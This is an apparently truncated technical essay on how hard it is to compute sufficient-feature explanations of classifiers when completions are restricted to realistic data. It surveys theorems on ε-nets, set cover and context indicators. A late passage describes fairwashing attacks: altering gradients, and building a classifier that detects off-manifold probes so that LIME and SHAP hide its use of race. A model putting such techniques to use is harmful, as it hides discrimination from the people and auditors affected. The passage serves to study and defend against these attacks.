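Someone who has a candidate set must still check it, and a manifold contains infinitely many points. An ε-net replaces them with a finite list of data points, chosen so that every data point lies within distance ε of one on the list. For the mug, one photograph for each combination of degree and centimetre along a one-metre rail makes a net of 36,000 photographs, regardless of the number of pixels.

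The net is useful only if the classifier's scores change slowly as the input moves. Let g(y) be the network's score for the class of x minus its highest score for any other class, so y gets the same class as x whenever g(y) is positive. Suppose g has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that moving the input by a distance r changes g by at most Lr. Checking S means testing whether g(z) > Lε for every net point z whose values on S are within ε of those of x. If they all pass, S is sufficient for every realistic completion, including those not in the net. Any such completion y has a net point z within ε. Since y agrees with x on S, z is within ε of x on S, so the check included z. Moving from z to y changes g by at most Lε, so g(y) is positive.

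The test has to accept near-agreement because pixel values are finely graded. Hardly any photograph in the net would match x exactly on even a few pixels, so a test that required exact agreement would pass nearly every set without comparing it with any photograph. Accepting near-agreement means that the test can reject good sets, because a net point may nearly agree with x although no exact completion lies close to it, or g may be small there without changing sign.

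The larger the Lipschitz constant L, the finer the net must be. If g is at least 0.5 at every net point that nearly agrees with x, and L = 10, the set passes once ε is below 0.05. Doubling L to 20 halves the required ε, which multiplies the size of the net by about 2ᵈ. At d = 26, the lowest estimate of ImageNet's intrinsic dimension, that is a factor of about 67 million.

Since y and z are both real data, L only has to limit how much g changes between real inputs. Small adversarial changes can sharply change the output of many networks, but L doesn't have to cover changes that lead off the manifold. The usable L could therefore be much smaller than one that holds for all inputs. It would also be harder to prove, because a bound for the manifold alone requires knowing where the manifold is, whereas a bound for all inputs follows from multiplying bounds on the network's layers.

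Kiani and colleagues use a net in a similar way to prove a theorem about learning networks. They call a manifold of fixed dimension efficiently sampleable if a number of random samples polynomial in n and 1/ε forms a net that covers all but a small share of the data. Under standard regularity conditions, the number of samples is roughly the manifold's volume divided by εᵈ. On efficiently sampleable manifolds, an algorithm that interpolates between samples can learn, in polynomial time, any network with a fixed number of layers and polynomially bounded width and weights. They also construct manifolds without small nets, on which learning is provably hard.

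If we carry this over to explanations, the check takes polynomial time for fixed d, though the exponent grows with d. The data that the net misses is a bigger problem here than in learning, where it adds only a little to the average error. The completions of x may be a tiny share of the data, and the net could miss all of them.

When a small net exists, checking a set of features, with a safety margin of Lε, drops from coNP to P. Deciding whether some set of at most k features passes this check drops from Σ₂ᵖ to NP, and the remaining difficulty is choosing the set.

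### Using a dataset as the list

A dataset that is dense enough can serve as a net, so nobody has to construct one. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, define sufficiency relative to a sample of m inputs. A set S is sufficient for x if every input in the sample that agrees with x on S has the same class as x. In one of their examples, a classifier with four binary features returns 1 if the first two are both 1 or the last two are both 1. The sample is 0100, 0101, 0110, 0011, 1111 and 1101. Over all 16 possible inputs, the decision for 1111 has two subset-minimal sufficient sets, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Over the sample, feature 1 is enough, because every sampled input with a 1 in the first place also has a 1 in the second.

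Checking a set takes one scan of the sample, in time proportional to mn. The dropping procedure needs about n scans, and Cooper and Amgoud prove that finding a subset-minimal set therefore takes time proportional to at most mn². The classifier can be a black box, since the procedure only uses its decisions on the m inputs. By comparison, exhaustively checking a set of k features needs Nⁿ⁻ᵏ runs of the classifier if each feature has N values. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, give the example of a dataset from the review site Yelp with 34 features, where a typical explanation involves 10 of them, so the exponent is 24.

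The dropping procedure is even faster if it keeps a count, for each input of another class, of the features in S on which that input differs from x. A feature can be dropped unless one of these inputs differs from x on that feature and no other feature in S. Testing and dropping a feature then requires looking at only one column of the data, so the whole procedure takes time proportional to mn. At a billion comparisons per second, a million photographs of ImageNet's size would take two and a half minutes instead of almost nine months.

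None of these running times depends on d, so a dataset of pure noise would be just as quick to scan. Intrinsic dimension matters because it affects how many examples a dataset needs before the absence of a counterexample means much. A sample that has to work as a net can be reasonably small only if d is low.

When a sample is too sparse, explanations can contradict each other. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a classifier that decides whether an animal is a mammal. It explains that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and that an eagle is not because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two explanations together imply that it is and is not a mammal. If the sample had included a platypus, one of the explanations would have been ruled out.

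Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, proved that this problem is unavoidable for subset-minimal sets. No method can always return an explanation made of the input's own feature values, never include a feature that is redundant for the sample, and never give compatible explanations for different classes. They describe polynomial-time methods that avoid contradictions but give up minimality. The check with a net and a Lipschitz bound also avoids contradictions among real inputs, because any set that passes is sufficient for all of them. It gives up some minimality too, because it can reject smaller sets that are sufficient.

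### The smallest set as a covering problem

Finding a minimum sufficient set over a sample is an instance of set cover, the standard problem of picking as few sets as possible that together contain every element. The elements are the sampled inputs whose class differs from that of x, and each feature covers the elements that differ from x on that feature. A set of features is sufficient if and only if it covers every element.

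For 11000111 and the 13 strings with a single run of two or three zeros, the elements to cover are the seven strings with a run of two zeros. The minimum sufficient set is {3, 5}. Together, these two features cover all seven strings, and each covers one that no other feature covers.

Set cover is NP-hard, and any instance of it can arise here, even for a simple classifier. To encode an instance, x is all zeros, the classifier returns 1 if any feature is 1, and each element becomes an input with ones at the features that cover it. But set cover is much easier to approximate than the general problem, where all completions are allowed. The greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the feature that covers the most uncovered inputs, and its result is at most about 1 + ln m times the size of the minimum, or about 15 times for a million inputs. For the general problem, no efficient algorithm can guarantee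 even a factor of n^(1−α), unless P = NP.

The greedy algorithm can still miss the minimum in small cases. In the example with the 13 strings, features 3, 4 and 5 each cover five of the seven strings. If the algorithm breaks the tie by choosing feature 4, it still needs both 3 and 5, so it ends with three features instead of two.

Credit scoring already uses this approach. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2023), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, solve a minimum set cover problem to explain individual decisions of credit-risk models trained on data from FICO, a credit-scoring company. They report that this produces short rules within seconds for any type of model. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), for example, the program explains one applicant's rating with a rule about two features. The model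 predicts a high risk of default for all 700 people in the data with an external risk estimate below 63 and a revolving-debt burden above 73.

These rules hold for the records in the dataset, but they often fail beyond it. Geng and colleagues tested such rules on every combination of feature values. For the Adult dataset, which contains census records, 97.4% of the rules from the set-cover method failed. In their example, a loan applicant named Alice has ten open accounts. If the few customers in the database with ten accounts were all refused loans, the rule "ten open accounts lead to a refusal" holds for the database, although other applicants with ten accounts might get a loan. But the test includes combinations that no real person has, so the 97.4% figure doesn't show how often the rules would fail for real people.

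Geng and colleagues also show how to do without a complete list. A counterfactual is an input on which the classifier makes a different decision, and they prove that every valid rule must involve at least one feature that the counterfactual changes. Their program starts with a short rule and searches for a counterfactual that satisfies it. If the search succeeds, the program adds one of the changed features to the rule and searches again. This is the covering problem with its elements generated only as needed. In principle, the same method could search for counterfactuals on the data manifold without storing a net.

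### Matching data points and pasting values

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues also study explanations computed from a dataset, and one of their theorems seems to contradict the fast running times above. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a subset-minimal sufficient set for a single decision of a neural network, even if the dataset contains only one point, and none can guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the minimum.

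The conflict seems to come from what counts as a completion. Cooper and Amgoud count only the data points that agree with x on S. Bassan and colleagues define relevance in the same way, but in their hardness proof they replace the data point's values on S with those of x and run the classifier on this hybrid. Their x is all ones and the only data point is all zeros, so the hybrid has ones exactly at the features in S. The classifier returns 1 if the hybrid satisfies a given formula or if every feature is 1. Choosing S therefore amounts to choosing an assignment for the formula, and finding a sufficient set smaller than the whole input solves SAT. If completions had to be actual data points, fixing any one feature would exclude the all-zeros point, and the problem would be trivial.

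The hardness theorem therefore applies to pasted completions and is compatible with Cooper and Amgoud's running times. This matters in practice because pasting is an easy way to produce completions from a dataset. An image that joins the left half of one photograph to the right half of another is usually off-manifold. A program that uses such images is no longer restricted to real data, so the argument that low dimension makes the problem easier no longer applies.

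Bassan and colleagues show that when one set of features has to serve for all inputs, a subset-minimal set can be found in polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. For each data point, they take the data points that agree with it on the chosen features and find the share that have the same class. The set's score is the average of these shares. Adding a feature may lower the share for one input, but it never lowers the average, so the dropping procedure finds a subset-minimal set for any threshold by comparing all pairs of data points.

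Bassan and colleagues' guarantee of finding sets close to the minimum requires independent features. It relies on supermodularity, which means that adding a feature to a large set raises the score at least as much as adding it to a smaller set inside it. They show that dependence can break this property, using a classifier that copies feature 1. If feature 2 is correlated with feature 1, adding it to the empty set raises the score from 0.52 to 0.60, but adding it to {1} doesn't change it. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the guarantee doesn't extend to photographs.

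### Sets that only identify the image

A set of features can be sufficient without explaining anything. If a few exact pixel values occur together in only one photograph, they are sufficient simply because they identify that photograph. They would be equally sufficient if the classifier had assigned each photograph a class at random. This objection applies to the coordinate-counting argument, which does not involve the classifier.

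A pixel value in a photograph is typically one of 256 levels, so three values have nearly 17 million possible combinations. If these were equally common, a given photograph would match an average of 0.06 others in a million on all three. Real pixel values are less evenly spread, but a handful from different parts of the photograph would probably still be enough to distinguish it from the others. A program that looks for the smallest sufficient set over a large collection of photographs would then return a few pixels for almost every image, whatever the classifier.

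Cooper and Amgoud discuss a related problem that arises when features are dependent. In one of their examples, the classifier uses only feature 1, but feature 1 must be 0 whenever feature 2 is. For the input 00, {2} is then a sufficient set, although the classifier doesn't use feature 2. There can be many such sets. Suppose a classifier uses only the last of 21 features, and this feature is 1 exactly when at least ten of the others are. For the input of all ones, the subset-minimal sufficient sets are the last feature alone and 184,756 sets of ten features that the classifier doesn't use.

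To fix this, they compare the coverage of sufficient sets, meaning the inputs each set applies to. In the example with two features, {1} covers 00 and 01, while {2} covers only 00, so they discard {2}. Over a sample, finding an explanation that passes this test takes time at most proportional to m²n², which is still polynomial. But the test discards a set only if another sufficient set covers the same inputs and more. If every sufficient set of exact pixel values covers only one photograph, all the sets pass.

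The credit rules avoid the problem by using thresholds instead of exact values, so that many people satisfy the same rule. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) defines the support of a rule as the number of records that satisfy it, so a rule with a support of 700 applies to many people, not just one. *Explaining with Greater Support* (2023) treats finding the rule with the most support as an optimisation problem. Rules without exceptions can be hard to find, so the method also accepts rules with a few exceptions in return for more support. This amounts to using δ-relevant sets with the dataset as the source of completions.

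Support also determines how much we can conclude from a scan about photographs outside the sample. This follows from elementary probability. Suppose a program scans a million random photographs for sets of ten features that are sufficient for x. With 99.9% confidence, for every set that passes, at most about one photograph in 8,000 agrees with x on the set but has a different class. If only one photograph in a million agrees with x on the set, this bound guarantees nothing about the completions. We can conclude that at least 90% of realistic completions keep the decision only if the set's support reaches about 1,300 photographs. The calculation doesn't use intrinsic dimension, so enough support can replace a net for relevance, though not for strict sufficiency.

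The tangent space can also be used to recognise a set that merely identifies an image. If the rows of S in the tangent basis have rank d, fixing S leaves no freedom near x, so S would be locally sufficient for any classifier. If the rank is lower, some freedom remains, and whether the decision holds depends on the classifier. Suppose the classifier reports whether the lamp is on the left or the right of its rail. A pixel on the wall behind the mug gets darker as the lamp moves away but doesn't change when the mug turns. Fixing this pixel fixes the lamp's position, so the decision stays the same even if the mug turns. Two pixels on the mug could also be sufficient, but only because they determine the entire photograph.

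Finding a set like the wall pixel is harder than pivoting. For small changes near x, the task is to find the fewest pixels whose rows combine to give the direction in which the classifier's score changes. This is the same as finding the sparsest solution to d linear equations in n unknowns, which is NP-hard in general. The solution never needs more than d pixels, so for a fixed d one can try all the candidates in polynomial time, but their number grows roughly like nᵈ. When d is low, finding a set that identifies a photograph among its neighbours takes little computation, but finding one that reflects what the classifier responds to takes much more.

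## The case that restricting explanations to real data leaves them hard or makes them harder

Explanations can take less computation on low-dimensional data if the algorithm has a list of data points or knows the tangent space. Often, though, the algorithm only has a program that checks whether an input is realistic. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir and colleagues found that when such a program decides which completions count, neural networks stay as hard to explain as before, while simpler classifiers can become harder to explain.

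### Sufficient sets within a context

The program is a context indicator π, with π(y) = 1 if the input y is realistic and π(y) = 0 otherwise. A set S is sufficient for x within the context if every completion y satisfies

π(y) = 1 → f(y) = f(x).

Unrealistic completions therefore cannot make S insufficient. If π accepts every input, this is the ordinary definition of a sufficient set. An algorithm that works for every indicator π must also work for the one that accepts everything, so in the worst case the restricted problem is at least as hard as the unrestricted one.

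Amir and colleagues consider a decision tree that separates small images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. Dropping features one at a time quickly finds a subset-minimal sufficient set for the tree. But a set of pixels that settles the decision for all images of the two digits may still not be sufficient, because filling in the other pixels with part of a cat can change the class. Excluding such completions requires an indicator that separates 0s and 1s from every other possible image. Building one can be much harder than telling the two digits apart, and may need a deep generative network that learns the distribution of the images. Explaining the simple tree then requires reasoning about a complicated network.

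### Why the indicator's difficulty carries over

Amir and colleagues proved that explaining a classifier within a context is at least as hard as explaining a classifier of the indicator's type with all completions allowed. So if the indicator is a neural network, explaining even a simple classifier within the context is at least as hard as explaining a neural network with all completions allowed.

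The proof starts with the problem of finding a small set that is sufficient for a neural network h on an input x over all completions. It reduces this to the same problem for a trivial classifier f in a complicated context. The classifier f returns 1 on x and 0 on every other string, and the context's indicator accepts exactly the strings that h puts in a different class from x. Every accepted string therefore differs from x, so f returns 0 on it. A set S is then sufficient for f within the context if and only if the indicator accepts no completion of S. This is equivalent to h giving every completion of S the same class as x, so S is sufficient for f within the context exactly when it is sufficient for h over all completions.

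For example, let h be the eight-bit classifier that detects three consecutive zeros, and let x be 11000111. Let f be a perceptron with weight 1 on the five features that are 1 in x, weight −1 on the other three, and a threshold of 4.5. The total for x is 5, and any other string totals at most 4. With all 256 strings allowed, the smallest sufficient set for f is all eight features, since changing any one of them changes the decision. If only the 149 strings without three consecutive zeros are realistic, the smallest sufficient set shrinks to {3, 4, 5}, the same as for h. The explanation is shorter, but finding it now requires solving the explanation problem for h.

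The theorem requires two conditions. Negating an indicator must give another indicator of the same type, and for any string there must be a classifier of the explained type that returns 1 on that string alone. The printed theorem swaps which condition applies to the indicators and which to the classifiers, but the surrounding text and the proof in the appendix both give the version used here. Neural networks, perceptrons and decision diagrams all meet both conditions.

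The proof explains an input x that is itself unrealistic, although the result is about realistic data. In the example, the indicator rejects 11000111 because it has three consecutive zeros. If the indicator is a neural network, it is easy to modify so that it accepts x too, though this repair is a deduction and not part of the published proof. The status of every other string stays the same, and x can't count against any set because a counterexample must have a different class from x. The sufficient sets are therefore unchanged, and the theorem now applies to a realistic input.

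### What happens to each type of classifier

The reduction also works for other explanation problems that depend on which completions change the decision. The table lists Amir and colleagues' results for three such problems when the indicator is a neural network. A decision diagram here is like a decision tree, but its branches can merge. Each path tests a feature at most once.

| Problem | Decision diagram, all completions | Perceptron, all completions | Either one, with a network as indicator |
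|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a sufficient set of at most k features exists | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Decide whether changing at most k features can flip the decision | P | P | NP-complete |
| Count the completions that change the decision | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The last column is the same for both classifiers, and it also gives the complexity for a neural network, with or without an indicator. The complexity changes most for perceptrons. Sorting the weights is enough to find a minimum sufficient set when all completions are allowed, but with a network as indicator, finding one is as hard as it is for any neural network.

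Subset-minimal sets also become harder to find. The dropping procedure is fast on a decision tree because it can check each set by following the branches. Within a context, the procedure must also check whether the indicator accepts any completion that reaches a branch of the other class. This check is NP-complete if the indicator is a neural network.

For neural networks, the complexity class is Σ₂ᵖ with or without the restriction, because one can absorb the indicator into the classifier and the result is still a neural network. The new classifier gives unrealistic inputs the class of x, as in Gorji and Rubin's conversion. Amir and colleagues build it by placing the two networks side by side and combining their outputs in further layers, so its size is roughly the sum of the two sizes. In practice the problem can still get harder, because a solver has to reason about two networks at once,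 and the indicator may be the larger one.

A decision tree classifier and an indicator that is also a decision tree can combine into a single tree. To explain a decision of class 0, one attaches a copy of the indicator's tree to every leaf where the classifier returns 1, then removes repeated tests. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each give a combined tree with at most a million leaves, so checking a set still takes polynomial time. Amir and colleagues claim the same for decision diagrams, but their construction seems to have a gap. Two paths with different values for a feature can merge before the diagram tests that feature again. Removing the repeated test then requires a separate copy of the node for each path, and the number of copies could grow exponentially.

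### Two simple rules can make a hard problem

Perceptrons can't absorb indicators that are also perceptrons, unless P = NP. Amir and colleagues prove this using subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given target.

Suppose four binary features have weights 3, 5, 8 and 12, and the target is 15. The classifier returns 1 if the weights of the features set to 1 add up to at most 15, and the indicator accepts an input as realistic if they add up to at least 15. The input to be explained is 1111, which has a total of 28 and gets class 0. A realistic input of the other class must total exactly 15, and only 1001 does. Finding the fewest changes that flip the decision while keeping the input realistic therefore involves solving subset sum, although the same problem takes polynomial time when unrealistic inputs are also allowed.

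Amir and colleagues prove this for the problem of flipping the decision, but the same construction shows that sufficiency also becomes harder to check. The empty set is sufficient within the context if and only if no selection of the numbers adds up to the target. Checking whether a set is sufficient is easy for a perceptron alone, but coNP-complete when a second perceptron determines which inputs are realistic.

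This hardness depends on details that may not apply to photographs. If the numbers are small, a program can solve subset sum quickly by tabulating every total that subsets of them can produce. If the features can take any value between 0 and 1, linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether a realistic completion changes the decision. Still, the example shows that a simple rule for what is realistic, combined with a simple classifier, can create a hard problem.

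### Allowing only nearby completions

Another way to exclude strange completions is to allow only those close to x. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) let each free feature take any real value within ε of its value in x. They proved that deciding whether a neural network has a sufficient set of at most k features is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

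Their proof takes the binary network from Barceló and colleagues' theorem and adds units that measure how far each feature is from the nearer of 0 and 1. If any of these distances is positive, the new network returns the class of x. Only completions made up entirely of zeros and ones can change the decision, so the sufficient sets are the same as for the binary network. But the proof sets ε, the allowed distance from x, above 1. Since x is binary, every other binary string is within that distance, and the restriction excludes none of the completions that made the original problem hard.

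A smaller ε does not by itself remove the hardness, because a layer added in front of the network can multiply every difference from x by 1.1/ε. Completions within ε of x then become completions within 1.1 of x, and the proof works as before. For ε = 0.01, the layer multiplies differences by 110, so the output can change 110 times as fast when the input changes.

To make the problem easier, we therefore have to limit both the size of the neighbourhood and how fast the network's output changes. Let g again be the score lead of x's class over the other classes, with Lipschitz constant L. If g(x) is greater than Lε, with L and ε measured in the same distance, no allowed completion changes the decision, so the empty set is sufficient. Image classifiers often don't meet this condition, since adversarial changes too small to notice can flip their decisions.

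Nearby completions also differ from realistic ones. If every pixel of a photograph can change independently, the neighbourhood around it has n dimensions, however low the intrinsic dimension of photographs is. Almost all the images in that neighbourhood are the original photograph with random noise added. The results about neighbourhoods therefore don't directly apply when completions are restricted to the data manifold.

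Bassan and colleagues also showed that, in their setting, finding a sufficient set within a factor n^(1/2−α) of the minimum size is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for any α above 0, where n is the number of features. The proof starts from a hardness result about logical formulas with an exponent close to 1. The exponent drops to about 1/2 because the construction makes many copies of a formula's variables, so a formula with m variables can give a network with about m² features.

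A much tighter restriction replaces all free features with fixed values, such as black for every free pixel. Each set then has only one completion, so checking it takes a single run of the network. This lowers the complexity of finding a minimum set from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to NP-complete, but the problem is still hard.

A construction from their paper shows why choosing the set remains hard. Let each feature stand for a person at a party, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and let f return 1 unless two strangers are both present. The explained input is all zeros, and every free feature becomes 1. A set is sufficient if the people whose features are free all know one another. The smallest sufficient set therefore leaves the largest group of mutual acquaintances free. Finding that group is the maximum clique problem, which is NP-hard.

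### Logical constraints and probability distributions

Experts can sometimes express which cases are realistic as a logical formula, such as "no patient receives both drugs". Cooper and Amgoud analysed the complexity of explanations under such constraints and of explanations from samples. A constraint can make even a trivial classifier hard to explain, as a small example shows.

Suppose f returns the first feature and x is all ones. The constraint allows x and any string that starts with 0 and whose other features satisfy a formula Φ. The empty set is sufficient for x if and only if no allowed string starts with 0, which means that Φ is unsatisfiable. Checking whether the empty set is sufficient therefore determines whether Φ is satisfiable, even though f depends on only one feature.

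Many practical constraints are much simpler than Φ. "Never both A and B" and "A implies B" each involve only two features, and fast algorithms can decide whether a list of such rules can all hold at once. To check a set for a decision tree, a program can go through the branches that agree with x on the set and end in the other class, testing for each whether the rules allow an input that follows it. This takes polynomial time, so the dropping procedure remains fast. Finding a minimum set is still hard, as it is for trees without constraints. The effect of a constraint therefore depends on its form, not only on how many inputs it excludes.

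For δ-relevant sets, the restriction comes from the probability distribution of the completions. Bassan and colleagues point out that the problem remains NP^PP-hard for any family of distributions that includes the uniform one, such as the family of all distributions with independent features or the family of Markov models, in which each feature depends on the one before it. An algorithm for the whole family would have to handle the uniform distribution, for which the problem is already hard. This argument doesn't apply to a particular distribution far from uniform, such as that of photographs.

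When completions are made by pasting the values of x into other data points, explanations are hard to find for tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees, as well as for neural networks. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, finding a subset-minimal δ-relevant set from a dataset is intractable for tree ensembles.

The distribution also affects how hard it is to compute Shapley values, a different kind of explanation that divides a classifier's output among the features according to their average contributions. Amir and colleagues cite Van den Broeck and colleagues, who found a gap in complexity between distributions with independent features and naive Bayes distributions, in which the features are independent once the value of one hidden variable is known. Marzouk and de la Higuera have studied Shapley values under Markov models.

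### The cost of drawing realistic completions

Checking a δ-relevant set by sampling takes 220 completions at γ = 0.1. Generating uniform completions requires almost no compute, because a program can fill in the free features with random values. But realistic completions have to come from the distribution of photographs that agree with x on the fixed pixels.

The most direct method is to draw whole photographs from a large collection and keep those that match S. If S fixes three pixel values and all their combinations are equally common, collecting 220 matches would take about 3.7 billion photographs. Fixing a fourth value would raise this to almost a trillion. The actual numbers would be lower, because real pixel values are correlated and near matches can be accepted, but they would still grow quickly with the size of S.

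A generative model can fill in the missing pixels without searching a collection, but the result of the check then depends on how well the model has learned the distribution of images. Amir and colleagues note that modelling this distribution is often harder than the original classification task. If the model leaves out an unusual but real kind of photograph, a set of pixels can pass the check even though it fails for photographs of that kind.

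Even a perfect description of the data may not help, because completing a partial input can be hard even when drawing whole inputs is easy. Suppose a program produces black-and-white images with 101 pixels. It sets the first 100 pixels at random, then makes the last one white if the first 100 satisfy a formula Φ or are all white, and black otherwise. The program can produce a new image almost instantly.

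Let x be the all-white image, and let S contain only the last pixel. The last pixel of any completion must then be white, so the other 100 pixels must satisfy Φ or be all white. If Φ has a satisfying assignment, at least half of all random completions contain one. A fast program for drawing these completions could therefore solve the satisfiability problem, if the same construction is repeated for formulas of every size.

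This example has 100 independent pixels, so its data are not low-dimensional. In the turntable example, one scan through the net of 36,000 photographs finds all those that nearly match x on any fixed set of pixels, and these serve as approximate completions. A low intrinsic dimension could save a lot of work in drawing completions, if someone can build such a list.

### The reply from low dimension

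The theorems of Amir and colleagues cover arbitrary indicators of a given type and don't assume that the realistic inputs form a smooth or low-dimensional set, so the hard contexts in the proofs need not resemble real data. In the eight-bit example, after the repair that makes x realistic, the indicator accepts 150 of the 256 strings, while real photographs are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible images.

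A problem that is hard in general can be easy in a special case. Dominating set, the problem behind the hardness result for decision trees, is NP-complete for graphs in general but takes linear time when the graph is a tree. Low-dimensional contexts might be another such case. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case analysis may change for particular parameters, and suggest that approximations designed for a particular context could have lower complexity. Intrinsic dimension would be a natural parameter to try.

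Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, surveyed the complexity of explanations that describe how an input could change. They report that requiring plausible inputs seems to make these explanations hard to compute, but that the effect of this requirement on complexity remains largely unknown. They add that complexity theorists have not yet analysed other definitions of plausibility, such as those based on causal relationships.

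The reply has a weakness when the indicator is a trained network. Such a network typically computes a continuous score and accepts an input if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the score function has a Lipschitz constant of 10 and a photograph's score exceeds the threshold by 0.1. The network then accepts every input less than 0.01 away, in all n directions. The set of accepted inputs therefore has dimension n, even if the photographs lie on a manifold of much lower dimension. By the rescaling argument, a neighbourhood of this size can contain hard instances if the classifier's output can change quickly. A solver that searches for a completion with another class could also return an image that the indicator wrongly accepts and that no camera would produce.

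A perfect indicator for a tiny set of realistic inputs can be just as unhelpful, because it can confirm that a string is realistic without helping to find that string. Suppose the classifier returns the first feature and Φ has at most one satisfying assignment. Then there are at most two realistic inputs, x and possibly one other string. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1986 that deciding whether such a formula has a satisfying assignment is essentially as hard as satisfiability in general. Checking whether the empty set is sufficient is therefore hard, even though the context has at most two members and its intrinsic dimension is 0.

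A list of the realistic inputs would make this problem trivial, and even a few random examples might be enough. If both strings are equally common, ten examples will include both with 99.8% probability. If the second string makes up only one input in a million, ten examples will almost certainly miss it. The empty set is then δ-relevant for any δ up to 0.999999, but it is not strictly sufficient. How a restriction to real data affects how hard it is to find an explanation therefore depends on whether the algorithm receives examples or only an indicator, and on whether rare exceptions matter.

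## The case for explanations that also hold for unrealistic inputs

Low intrinsic dimension can make explanations easier to compute only if unrealistic completions are left out. If an explanation must hold for those too, the completions fill all n dimensions of the input space, and the dimension of the data no longer affects how hard the explanation is to compute. The main reason to include them is that a classifier can have faults that never show up on its usual data.

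### A boat detector that looks for water

Wäldchen and colleagues imagine a faulty boat classifier that detects water instead of boats. Suppose someone fixes the boat's pixels in a photograph and fills in the rest from a distribution in which boats are always on water. Every completed image then has water around the boat, so the decision never changes and the boat appears to be the reason for it. The classifier looks sound, although it would also label a duck on a pond as a boat. If the distribution doesn't link boats to water, the decision holds only when the water is fixed too, which reveals the fault.

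A version with two features shows when the fault stays hidden. One feature records whether the photograph shows a boat, the other whether it shows water, and the photograph being explained shows both. The table lists the features that are sufficient on their own for the decision "boat".

| Photographs that can occur | Water detector | True boat detector |
|---|---|---|
| both or neither | boat, water | boat, water |
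| also water without a boat | boat, water | boat |
| also a boat without water | water | boat, water |
| all four combinations | water | boat |

In the first row, explanations restricted to the data cannot distinguish the two classifiers. Adding photographs of empty water reveals a difference, because water alone is then sufficient only for the faulty classifier. But the boat is also still sufficient for the faulty classifier, so a program that returns just one minimum set might return the boat and miss the fault. Adding photographs of boats on trailers would rule out that answer.

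### Classifiers altered where there are no data

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender 1 for men and −1 for women, and approves positive scores. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* to show how the bank could hide its discrimination. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant, so adding 1,000 times it to the score changes no decision. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. A gradient-based explanation, which measures how fast the score changes with each feature, then points to the applicant's finances.

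Anders and colleagues also proved a general result. If the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold, then for any classifier with bounded gradients there is another that gives the same output on all the data, but whose gradients closely match almost any chosen map. The data determine the gradient only in the d directions along the manifold and leave the other n − d directions free. Low dimension therefore makes gradient explanations easier to fake, although it might make some explanations easier to compute. If no entry of either map exceeds 0.5, the mean squared difference between the new gradients and the chosen map is at most d/n. For ImageNet, where the highest estimate of d is 43, that is less than 0.0003.

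The theorem doesn't guarantee that training can find such a classifier, so Anders and colleagues tested this on three sets of small images. They trained copies of networks to keep the original outputs while producing gradient maps shaped like the number 42. The structural similarity between the new maps and the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and classification accuracy changed by only about 0.2 percent.

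Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, attacked two popular tools that don't need gradients. LIME makes many altered copies of an input and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on them. SHAP estimates Shapley values by replacing some features with values from background data. Many of these altered inputs don't resemble real records, and a second classifier can learn to detect them. Slack and colleagues built a classifier that uses only race when an input looks real and a harmless feature when it doesn't.

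They tested the attack on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every held-out defendant. The version built to fool SHAP stopped it from ranking race first for 84% of them. The SHAP result is weaker because that version also changed many decisions on real data. The classifier that fooled LIME made the same decisions on the held-out records as one that uses only race, but the one that fooled SHAP agreed with the race-only classifier on just 91% of them. On a dataset about crime in American communities, that agreement fell to 75%.

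Both attacks show that gradients, LIME and SHAP can be poor evidence about real decisions. However, the altered classifiers do differ from the originals, and the difference can matter once the data change. While the tax rate is 40%, no realistic input distinguishes the bank's original classifier from the altered one. If the rate rises to 41%, the original score stays the same, but the altered score falls by 10 for an applicant whose income is 1 on the bank's scale. The altered classifier then rejects both men and women with that income.

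Strict sufficiency over all completions withstands this kind of manipulation. Gorji and Rubin proved that a set sufficient for all completions is also sufficient for the realistic ones. In the COMPAS example, a set that leaves race free therefore fails if any real defendant matches it but gets the other decision because of race. If income and taxes can vary widely, the altered loan classifier's only sufficient set over all completions contains all three features, so it includes gender but no longer singles it out. Manipulation can make a strictly sufficient set larger, but every real applicant who matches the set still gets the same decision.

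A δ-relevant set with random completions lacks this protection. If the detector classifies nearly all random completions as unreal, the classifier decides those completions using the harmless feature. That feature alone is then δ-relevant for every defendant for whom it gives the same result as the race-based decision.

### Adversarial patches and the size of sufficient sets

Strictly sufficient sets have a serious drawback for images, because they may have to include a large share of the pixels to rule out adversarial patches. Suppose that controlling any half of the 2,500 pixels in any 50 × 50 square of a 224 × 224 photograph is enough to flip the decision. A sufficient set must then fix more than half of the pixels in every such square. Sixteen of these squares fit in the photograph without overlapping, so the set needs at least 20,016 of the 50,176 pixels. For the faulty boat detector,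 it would probably include water, sky and boat, and so do little to show that the water was the problem.

A δ-relevant set can ignore rare patches, so it can be small enough to be informative. But it depends on the classifier's average behaviour over random completions, and that behaviour can be manipulated.

Requiring realistic completions excludes many patches, but not necessarily all, because someone can print a patch and hold it in front of a camera, which produces a real photograph. Whether an explanation should allow for this depends on whether people will try to fool the classifier.

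### The case for keeping to the data

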